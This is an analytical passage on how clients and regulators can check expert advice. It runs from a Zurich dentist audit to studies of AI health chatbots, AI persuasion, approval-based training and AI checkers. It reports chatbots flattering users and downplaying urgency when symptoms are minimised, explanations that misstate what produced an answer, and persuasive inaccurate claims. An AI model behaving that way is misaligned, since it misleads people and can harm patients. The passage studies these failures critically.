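It also revealed a pattern that no single patient could have noticed. On some visits the man wore cheap clothes and carried an old backpack, and on others he wore a good suit and an expensive watch. Gottschalk and colleagues found that 38% of dentists recommended a filling when he wore the cheap clothes and 20% when he wore the suit. If he also said that he had sent his X-ray to an online service for a diagnosis, the figure was 27% in either outfit. The researchers considered several explanations for the difference but could not choose between them.

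Another finding could help an inspector who has no dental training. Swiss dentists must display their price level in the practice, but about 60% of those in the study did not. Those who displayed it were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a filling, after adjustment for other differences. Perhaps people who follow one rule tend to follow others. But if inspectors started treating the notice as a sign of honesty, every dentist would put one up, and it would no longer help inspectors identify the honest ones.

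Audits of this kind are difficult to organise. The patient's condition has to be stable, other dentists have to agree on the right treatment, and the examination must not harm him. Gottschalk and colleagues sent more than 6,000 emails to find candidates and received 49 replies. The reference dentists re-examined the chosen patient after 30, 60, 120 and 180 visits to check that his teeth had not changed.

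A test patient can also uncover only some kinds of bad advice. Researchers could not test for undertreatment, because it would be unethical to send someone who urgently needs treatment and let dentists repeatedly turn him away. If a regulator used only healthy test patients, dentists would learn that they could get into trouble for unnecessary drilling but not for leaving out needed treatment. An audit also can't show whether a dentist was greedy or mistaken, so the regulator may not know whether to fine her or retrain her.

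### Five instruments compared

Licensing, peer review, liability, audits and separation of roles all bring in people who can judge better than the client, but at different times and with different evidence.

| Instrument | Who judges | What they see | When | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A board, usually with members of the profession on it | Training and examination results | Before the adviser starts work | The board does not see how she treats clients later |
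| Peer review | Colleagues | Her records and X-rays | Usually after treatment | They may protect her or share her mistake |
| Malpractice liability | A court, with expert witnesses | One case in detail | After harm, if the client sues | Clients seldom notice unnecessary treatment |
| Audit | Inspectors or researchers | A sample of cases, perhaps with test clients | During or after the work | Advisers may cheat where nobody checks |
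| Separation of roles | An adviser who earns nothing from the treatment | The client | Before treatment | It costs more, and secret payments can defeat it |

#### Licensing

A licence protects patients from people who have never studied dentistry, but it did not prevent the unnecessary recommendations in Zurich. Gottschalk and colleagues also found no significant differences between dentists who had trained in different countries.

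An adviser's knowledge may also matter less than her effort. Gottschalk and colleagues describe a study in India that sent test patients to public and private health care providers. The private providers lacked medical qualifications, but they made more effort, and their diagnoses and treatments were no worse than those in the public sector. Doctors who worked in both sectors gave better care in their private clinics. Their training was the same, so a licensing board would have seen no difference. Still, the study is a poor argument for abolishing licences, since 70% of the providers gave unnecessary treatment.

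#### Peer review

Another dentist can judge an X-ray as well as the dentist who took it, but she may not want to report what she sees. In a small town, two dentists may refer patients to each other, and the one who reviews this year may be under review next year. A review board can reduce the problem by removing names from the records and sending them to reviewers in another region. It can also include old cases with known answers to check whether the reviewers are too lenient.

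An error that reviewers share is harder to deal with. Suppose three randomly chosen Zurich dentists decide by majority vote whether the patient needed his filling. If each has an independent 28% chance of favouring it, they will approve it about 19% of the time. With five dentists, the figure is about 14%.

These figures are too pessimistic if some of the dentists recommended the filling for the money. A reviewer doesn't earn the fee, so even a greedy dentist might judge a colleague's X-ray honestly. But if the dentists believed that shallow decay needed drilling, removing the fee would not help. If most of the profession believed it, a larger panel would be more likely to approve the filling, and reviewers might discipline a dentist who told her patients to wait.

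Reviewers who apply their profession's own standards can't discover that one of its practices is wrong, just as the board of phrenologists couldn't. A court may also miss the error if it asks only whether other dentists would have done the same.

#### Separating diagnosis from treatment

A regulator could remove a dentist's reason to give bad advice instead of checking the advice. One dentist would read the X-ray and another would do the filling, so the first would gain nothing by recommending it. Zurich already has part of such a system, because patients can have X-rays taken at dental hygiene practices, which concentrate on prevention. The patient in the study said he had done this, but he then took the X-ray to a dentist who would both interpret it and earn the fee for any filling.

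There is some evidence that payment for treatment affects advice. In Japan, where many doctors sell the drugs they prescribe, researchers found that prescriptions responded to the profit on each drug. In an audit of Chinese hospitals, doctors prescribed more expensive drugs to patients with insurance, but only if the doctors would receive a share of the money. The Chinese case also shows that separating prescribing from selling can fail, because a doctor who does not sell drugs still has an interest in them if the pharmacy pays her.

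Separating diagnosis from treatment has other drawbacks. The patient pays for two appointments, and the second dentist may not know everything the first one noticed. According to a study that Dulleck and colleagues cite, combining diagnosis and treatment made care for coronary artery disease more expensive but in some conditions led to better health. Paying advisers a fixed sum instead of a fee for each treatment does not always help either. Angerer and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people playing doctors provided too many services when paid for each service and too few when paid a fixed sum for each patient.

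For a shallow cavity, separation is probably the best of the five. The decision can wait for a second appointment, and the patient gets disinterested advice before anyone drills. Separation is much less suitable for a patient with a burst appendix, who can't wait. It also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, so a regulator would still need audits to check whether the disinterested dentists were giving good advice.

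### Reasons the public can follow

All five instruments leave most of the judging to experts, and a public that distrusts the experts may want to judge for itself. It could require dentists to publish their results and to justify their decisions in terms that anyone can understand. The philosopher Onora O'Neill criticised such demands in her BBC Reith Lectures, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002). She argued that people who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth", so that transparency produces more deception and gives the public less reason to trust them.

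Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks the damage can go further, because experts may change what they do as well as what they say. His argument has four steps:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to people who are not experts.
2. Many of the experts' actual reasons are not available to those people.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer reasons that the public can follow.
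4. This pressure distorts what they do and say.

The second step is the most important. It applies to the dentist who struggles to explain why a patch is decay, and to Nguyen's example of a paediatrician who can tell at a glance that a baby is seriously ill from its colour, movement and eye contact. If the paediatrician could act only on reasons she could explain to an outsider, she would have to work like a beginner, who follows simple rules because she has not yet learned to see more.

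Nguyen distinguishes three degrees of distortion. Suppose a health authority publishes how many of each dentist's patients return with toothache within a year. Patients can easily understand this figure, and it seems a reasonable measure of quality.

- Deception: the dentist treats her patients as before, but records some of the toothaches as sensitive gums.
- Limitation: she stops leaving a cavity alone if there is any chance that it will hurt within the year, but otherwise uses her own judgement.
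- Guidance: she makes a low figure her aim, and fills every doubtful tooth to achieve it.

O'Neill was concerned with the first, which does the least harm to the patient's teeth because the dentist changes only her records. In the third, a measure intended to protect patients leads to more unnecessary fillings.

Nguyen gives three real examples. Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, for years relied mainly on how little each charity spent on running costs. Donors found this easy to understand, but charities competing for better ratings cut so many staff that the charities could no longer do their work properly. The US State Department judged other countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would appear to be failing. When members of Congress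 suspected the National Endowment for the Arts of favouritism, they complained that the plays it funded had sold too few tickets. Endowment officials could have replied that the plays were original, but Congress had no way to tell an honest judgement of originality from a favour to a friend.

This last example also contains the best reply to Nguyen. Some officials really do favour their friends, and an outsider can't tell which. Nguyen accepts this, and says that experts who work out of sight can use all their skill but can also be selfish, biased and careless. He thinks the public has to decide case by case how much of each risk to accept, and that close surveillance is most justified when the experts are likely to be corrupt and the people watching them are careful and well informed. According to Falling Walls' *How Intelligent Accountability Can Stop Bureaucratic Excess and Improve Governance*,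 O'Neill also wants experts held to account, but she considers the present culture of accountability misguided and wants more intelligent forms of it.

One compromise is to let other experts do the checking. A philosophy department could send its students' essays to philosophers in another department, who can recognise good work without reducing it to a number. But Nguyen admits that this would not satisfy a politician who suspects that all philosophy is worthless, because he would have no reason to trust the second department either. The same problem arises with peer review when a whole profession may be wrong.

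Nguyen's argument is weaker against the kind of oversight that would have helped in Zurich. The dentists there had a written guideline, so the correct advice did not depend on an intuition that only the treating dentist could have. Experts judged the teeth in the study, so no dentist had to explain herself to lay people for the public to learn how often dentists recommended an unnecessary filling.

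Dentists can still treat a published figure as a target, but results from test patients are harder to game than toothache statistics. A dentist doesn't know which patient is the test, so her only sure way to do well is to give the right advice to every patient who resembles the test patient. As before, the danger is that she will become too reluctant to drill if the test patients never need it.

### Aims, values and how the client fares

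Expert reviewers also need information that only the client can provide. Suppose a reviewer looks at a patient's X-ray and agrees that a tooth needs a crown. The patient may have wanted to spend as little as possible before moving abroad, and would then have chosen a plain filling that was likely to last five years. If the reviewer sees only the X-ray, she will approve the crown. To find the mistake, she has to ask the patient what he wanted or read it in the dentist's notes.

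How much each outcome matters also depends on the client, as it did for Mrs Montgomery. An auditor can check a dentist's estimate of how likely a cavity is to deepen within a year, but can't say whether the patient should accept that risk to avoid a filling now. Two patients can reasonably choose differently after the same advice, so an auditor who finds that similar teeth were treated differently should not assume that one of the dentists was wrong.

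Finally, the client can report his pain better than any inspector can measure it, and he may be the first to notice that a treatment has failed. In the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, clients had no expertise, but they could tell when they still had the problem. Of those who had just had an inadequate treatment, 32% bought in the next round, compared with 57% of those who had been cured.

A regulator can use such reports as long as it remembers which kinds of bad advice they reveal. Patients whose teeth still hurt will complain, and a trained person can investigate even though some of them will be wrong about the cause. Patients who have had unnecessary fillings will mostly be content, so a regulator that waits for complaints will hardly ever hear about dentists who do too much and has to look for them itself.

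## AI advisers

The patient in Zurich could also photograph his X-ray and ask an AI chatbot whether he needs a filling. It would answer within seconds, in plain language, and would earn nothing from the filling. If it told him that decay in the enamel often stops and that he could wait a year, he would get better advice than 50 of the 180 dentists gave him. But if it wrongly recommended a filling, he would have as little chance of noticing the mistake as he had with a dentist.

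### What changes with an AI system

A dentist who is asked about a lease will probably refer the patient to a lawyer, which shows him where her competence ends. A chatbot usually answers dental and legal questions in the same confident tone, so he gets no such sign. However, he can ask a chatbot many questions, at any hour, without feeling that he is wasting anyone's time. He can also ask it for the best argument against a filling, which a dentist who recommends one may not volunteer.

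A chatbot has no licence to lose and no money to pay a fine, so a regulator who wants to deter bad advice has to act against the company that provides the system or the professional who uses it.

An AI system also repeats its errors. The dentists in Zurich disagreed with one another, so a second visit gave the patient a fair chance of hearing that he could wait. If two practices use the same AI system and it misjudges this kind of cavity, both will give him the same wrong advice, and he may take their agreement for confirmation. An error that affects one client in a thousand would harm a few of one dentist's patients, but 5,000 people if five million used the system.

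The same uniformity makes an AI system easier to test. An examiner could show it 2,000 X-rays of teeth that a panel of dentists would leave alone, a longer test than any dentist would agree to take. If the system recommended a filling in 5% of cases, its true error rate on such X-rays would probably be between 4% and 6%.

An AI system's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that the steps a system lists are not necessarily the ones it took. Suppose a system has learned to associate decay with a mark that one clinic's X-ray machine leaves in the corner of the image. It could still write that a patch has the blurred edge typical of decay, and a patient who examined the edge would be checking a reason the system had not used. Dentists also misreport their reasons, sometimes without knowing it, but when a dentist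 points to a patch, the patient can be fairly sure that the dentist has at least looked at it.

An AI system may also be better at diagnosis than at recommending treatment. According to The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. If that is also true in dentistry, a patient should have more confidence in an AI system's finding of decay in the enamel than in its advice to have a filling. The mistake in Zurich was the advice to have a filling.

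### Describing the problem

An AI system that knows enough medicine can still give bad advice if the client describes his problem badly. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford measured the damage in a study that appeared in Nature Medicine in February 2026. With a group of doctors, they wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and gave them to 1,298 people in Britain, who had to say what might be wrong and what to do next. Some of these people used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024). The others used whatever they normally would, which was mainly Google. The researchers also entered the full scenarios into the chatbots themselves. A Reuters report, Newsmax's *Study* (2026), gives the results:

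| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

*AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a Business Standard article by a family doctor, describes a study the doctor helped conduct. People with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than people without one, and they were less likely to identify the condition.

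When people asked AI chatbots for health advice, about half the mistakes seemed to come from what users had typed, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains but left out where they were and how often they came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones.

In other conversations the chatbot named the right condition, but the participant failed to notice or remember it. Some participants misunderstood or ignored the advice, according to The New Indian Express' *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds*. These people had the information they needed but did not recognise its value, so describing their symptoms better would not have helped. The division between the two kinds of failure is rough because the researchers studied only about 30 conversations in detail.

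It would also be harsh to blame users for everything they left out. Two participants given the same scenario, bleeding on the brain, reported a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One called the headache the worst ever, and the chatbot sent him to hospital. The other called it terrible, and the chatbot told him to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how bad the headache was and how suddenly it had started. Bean doubts that patients should have to know which symptoms to mention, and thinks chatbots should ask.

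The participants were acting out illnesses they did not have, using chatbots that developers have since replaced. OpenAI told the New York Times that its current models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. But newer systems can still give advice before asking questions. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). Each of their four invented patients opened with a vague message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". In 9 of 12 cases, the first reply contained home-care advice.

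The vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped his insulin, a combination that can kill. None of the three systems began by asking about chronic illness or regular medicines. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask questions first, the systems stopped giving premature advice in all 12 runs, but only one asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply. Four cases, each run once per system, are too few to show how common such failures are, but they suggest that it is easier to make a system ask questions than to make it ask the right one.

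A system that interviews the client can still do much better than one that waits for him to volunteer everything. Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a chatbot that assessed their symptoms. In one version the user led the conversation, and in the other four the system drew out more information. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif et al., 2026) reports that these four were on average about 28% more accurate, counting an answer as right if its list of five possible conditions included the one a clinician had diagnosed. Users reported those diagnoses themselves, and only a minority reported one. The study did not measure whether users believed the chatbot or acted sensibly.

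Clients can mislead an AI system by giving their own opinion as well as by leaving out facts. In *SIM-UT* (2026), researchers simulated users who played down a symptom with remarks like "it's basically stopped", without adding any clinical information. Medical chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma were prone to lower the urgency of their advice in the next reply and close the matter. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines a service that OpenAI launched publicly in January 2026. According to Hua and colleagues' summary of the results, the service sent more than half of the emergencies for evaluation within a day or two instead of to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also became less urgent when family or friends had played down the symptoms.

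A patient who uploads an X-ray has less to describe, but an AI adviser would still need to ask about things the image does not show, such as whether he has an older X-ray and whether he is likely to come back in a year. If he types "It's only a stain, isn't it?", the adviser may also just repeat his guess in more polished language.

### Judging the answer

A client who describes his problem perfectly still has to decide whether to believe the answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a system from 2020, answer 150 medical questions from an online health platform. Four physicians rated its answers for accuracy. The researchers then showed a selection of answers to 96 lay people, who did not know whether a doctor or an AI system had written each one.

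| Answer | Considered valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The doctors' answers are a poor basis for comparison because they were short replies typed on a website, some were full of mistakes, and the researchers did not sort them by accuracy. "Low accuracy" also covers answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe". Even so, lay people accepted most of the answers that physicians doubted.

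Legal advice produced a similar preference. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, had UK lawyers and GPT-4o answer the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property. People who did not know the source were slightly more willing to act on GPT-4o's advice (7.23 against 6.74 on a scale from 1 to 9). A second group had the same preference (7.08 against 6.82). When people knew the source, the difference almost disappeared. In a third experiment, 110 people guessed the source better than chance. Many of them could therefore recognise the style of an AI system, but this is a different skill from recognising bad advice.

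One question came from someone whose father had a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o accepted the name and explained what that law prohibited. The lawyer concluded that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, whose section 5 concerns orders for particular roads. A reader without legal training can't tell from the two replies which adviser has the right law. The researchers did not ask participants to compare the advice with a correct answer, so the ratings don't show how often people preferred the worse advice.

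*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in AI answers with whether the answers were correct. Participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Given one right and one wrong answer, they were more confident in the right one about 59–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The systems' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time, so they contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations left out.

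In a second experiment the researchers varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident after long ones, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54%) than after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [B]" (57%). They were better at this when the wording matched the system's internal confidence, so that less certain answers were worded less confidently, but the researchers found this afterwards by selecting the ratings in which the two happened to match. Even in those cases, people's own final answers were no more accurate.

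If an AI adviser is unsure whether a dental patient needs a filling, saying so would help him more than further explanation about enamel, because he would know to ask someone else.

Some people distrust AI advice from the start. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, cites experiments in which people were less inclined to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. A patient who discounts everything a chatbot tells him about his teeth will avoid some unnecessary fillings, but he will probably also miss some that he needs.

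### More claims than anyone can check

An adviser who wants a particular answer can do more harm if he is persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for ten British policy proposals in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The people included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, an AI system had more than three times the effect of professional fundraisers on donations to a charity.

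The AI systems seem to have beaten the debaters by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and this association was about as strong for inaccurate claims as for accurate ones. Listeners hardly noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

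Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline comes too late to help a patient who has the filling the same week.

These systems had instructions to persuade, which most AI advisers don't have. But a chain of dental clinics could tell its chatbot to encourage treatment. Like a judge in a consultancy with an unusually eloquent consultant, the patient would then have three dozen claims to check and no opponent to point out the bad ones.

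### Training on approval

An AI system can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, even if no one intends it. Developers often show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the system to give more answers like the preferred one. When people can't tell which answer is better, they reward qualities they can see, such as confidence, detail and agreement with their own views.

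Suppose lay raters compare two answers about a shallow cavity, one correct but hesitant and the other wrong but convincing. In 20% of comparisons they notice the mistake and choose the correct answer. In the other 80% they go by their impression and choose the wrong answer seven times out of ten. The wrong answer wins 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7), so training on these choices pushes the system towards it. With these figures, the raters would have to notice the mistake at least 29% of the time for the correct answer to win more often.

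*SIM-UT* describes how training medical chatbots on satisfaction scores could encourage unsafe replies. A user who has just played down a symptom will find a reassuring reply helpful, so the scores will reward it even though it is unsafe. The paper cites a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which people rated replies that flattered or agreed with them as better and more trustworthy. Hospitals run the same risk when they reward doctors for satisfied patients.

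A developer can pay dentists, rather than lay people, to compare the dental answers. If they judged like the dentists in Zurich, 28% would prefer the unnecessary filling, but the majority's choices would still train the system to give the right advice. Dentists cost more, and a chatbot that answers questions on every subject would need raters from every field. The method also fails if most of the profession is wrong.

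### Who has to judge

Lawmakers and companies have several ways to protect clients from bad AI advice. Each relies on somebody's judgement.

| Safeguard | Who has to judge | If an AI system reads the patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for clinical software | The professional who uses it | It doesn't apply, because the software analyses an image |
| Human oversight under the EU AI Act | A competent person at the practice | The dentist must be able to overrule the reading |
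| EU right to explanation | The person affected | He probably can't use it |
| Professional sign-off | A licensed dentist | She may share the error or sign without looking |
| Liability of the provider | A court, with expert witnesses | He first has to suspect that the filling was unnecessary |
| Outside audit | Auditors, and the dentists who set the correct answers | They can find the error if they test the version he used |
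| A second AI system | The checking system, and whoever decides how strict it is | It may miss an omission or reject good advice |

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify for this exemption, although another, such as the one for general wellness products, may cover it. The distinction makes sense because a patient who sees the basis for a recommendation usually can't judge it.

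Software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption either, however well it explains its results. A simpler program might qualify, such as one where the dentist types in that the decay is confined to the enamel and is shown the guideline that recommends a check in a year. This might help a dentist who had forgotten the guideline more than a machine that reads X-rays would. But the law requires only that she be able to review the basis for the recommendation, and she may be too busy to do so.

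The EU's AI Act also relies on the people who use a system. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on them too much, and disregard their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These qualities may not prevent bad advice, since the fifty dentists in Zurich who recommended unnecessary fillings probably had all three.

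These duties are not yet in force. An amending law of July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates when the law took effect.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers listed uses such as emergency triage and the pricing of health insurance, but not a medical device that reads dental X-rays. It also applies only to decisions the organisation makes, and a dentist who recommends a filling leaves the decision to the patient. An explanation is most useful to a client who can find a false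 fact in it, such as an insurer's mistaken record that he smokes.

### A dentist's signature

Shekar and colleagues recommend that a physician at least filter out inaccurate advice before it reaches a patient. A dental practice could similarly have a dentist approve every recommendation its AI system makes.

If she opens the AI system's report first and approves whatever looks reasonable, her signature adds as little as the agreement of the guru's follower. The practice could ask her to read the X-ray and write down her own recommendation before she sees the report. This would provide a real second opinion, though the practice would lose some of the time the system was supposed to save.

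A dentist who reviews an AI system's advice can make it worse. One who believes in early drilling will overrule a system that correctly recommends waiting. Reviewers may also rate advice lower because it comes from an AI. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who didn't know the source of the answers rated those from the AI system and from doctors about equally, but physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers lower.

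Close supervision may be practical in a small clinic. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence that the system was safe. Such supervision would be hard to extend to the public. If a chatbot received a million health questions a day and each doctor could check 100 answers a day, the company would need 10,000 doctors.

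### Suing the provider

Patients seldom notice unnecessary fillings, so they will seldom sue over them, whether the advice came from a dentist or an AI. But a successful claim against an AI provider could achieve more than one against a dentist, because the provider's system has given similar advice to many other people. They can use the same evidence, and the provider can correct the system for all of them.

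The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect, a court may presume one, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely. This helps an injured lay person who can't examine the system, but they still need an expert to show that the advice was probably wrong.

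Fear of lawsuits could also make a provider too cautious, as it can a dentist. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that advice that isn't urgent enough may delay life-saving treatment, whereas advice that is too urgent mainly leads people to use more health care. A provider will expect more lawsuits over delayed treatment. Its chatbot might therefore send everyone with a dark patch on an X-ray to a dentist for treatment, and some dentists would be willing to drill even when it wasn't needed.

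### Outside audits

An auditor can test an AI system for undertreatment because she can give it X-rays of urgent cases without leaving anyone untreated. The researchers in Zurich could not test dentists for this. The auditor can also change one detail at a time, such as the patient's job or his own guess at the diagnosis, and see whether the recommendation changes.

Dentists still have to set the correct answers, and a panel that believed in early drilling would fail the better system. The audit also has to include lay users. If Bean and colleagues had tested only the chatbots, they would have reported a success rate of 94.9% in identifying conditions. Results also go out of date. Hua and colleagues tested an OpenAI model under the name "chat-latest", which refers to whichever version is current, so anyone repeating their test may get a different system.

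Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 both deal with outside audits of AI. As introduced, the California bill would have required auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. This matters to clients because they can't tell a careful auditor from one who approves whatever a customer pays her to approve.

Auditors who work inside an AI company could examine a new version of its system before the public uses it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, proposed such embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to having them. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The proposal mainly responds to the dangers of the most powerful systems, so these evaluators may never check routine professional advice, such as the reading of a dental X-ray.

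### A second AI system as checker

A second AI system is cheap enough to run as a check on every answer, including those no dentist has time to read. An answer's explanation can affect the check. Chen and colleagues tested five AI systems on 19 restaurant recommendations. In one task, a customer wanted an inexpensive French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The recommendation either met every requirement or failed one, and whenever it failed one, the checker had a customer review that revealed the problem.

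The researchers varied the record of work that came with the recommendation. Some recommendations had no record, while others had a short summary or a long list of steps. When a recommendation was wrong, the most elaborate records included a claim that the requirement it broke had been verified. The checkers still caught at least 99% of the errors, whichever record they saw.

The long records made some checkers reject correct work. When the reviews did not say which restaurant they were about, the five systems rejected 39% of correct recommendations that came without a record and 60% of those that came with a detailed one. Qwen3-Next's rate rose from 58% without a record to 96% with the most elaborate one, and it was almost as confident in its wrong rejections as in its correct approvals. Two Claude models changed much less. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name reduced wrong rejections,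 but in three of the five systems they still increased with longer records.

If a checker behaved like this with dental advice, and 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were bad, it would reject nearly all 50. It would also reject about 370 good ones if there were no records of work, or 570 if the records were detailed. A dentist would have to review about 420 or 620 rejected recommendations to find the bad ones. Patients who only need to wait a year would hear that the advice might be wrong.

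The restaurant task was also easier than the patient's problem, because the text always contained the decisive evidence. Advice to fill a shallow cavity usually goes wrong because of what it leaves out. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether AI judges could tell complete medical answers from incomplete ones. Given one of each, the judges would have ranked the complete answer higher 49% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinicians using these judges to find 90% of the answers they were looking for would still have had to read more than 90% of all the answers.

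A checker might do better if it had the Swiss guideline and an instruction to compare every recommendation with it. It could then detect that nobody had mentioned the option of waiting. But it would still need a correct reading of the decay's depth, and someone with dental training would have to choose the guideline.
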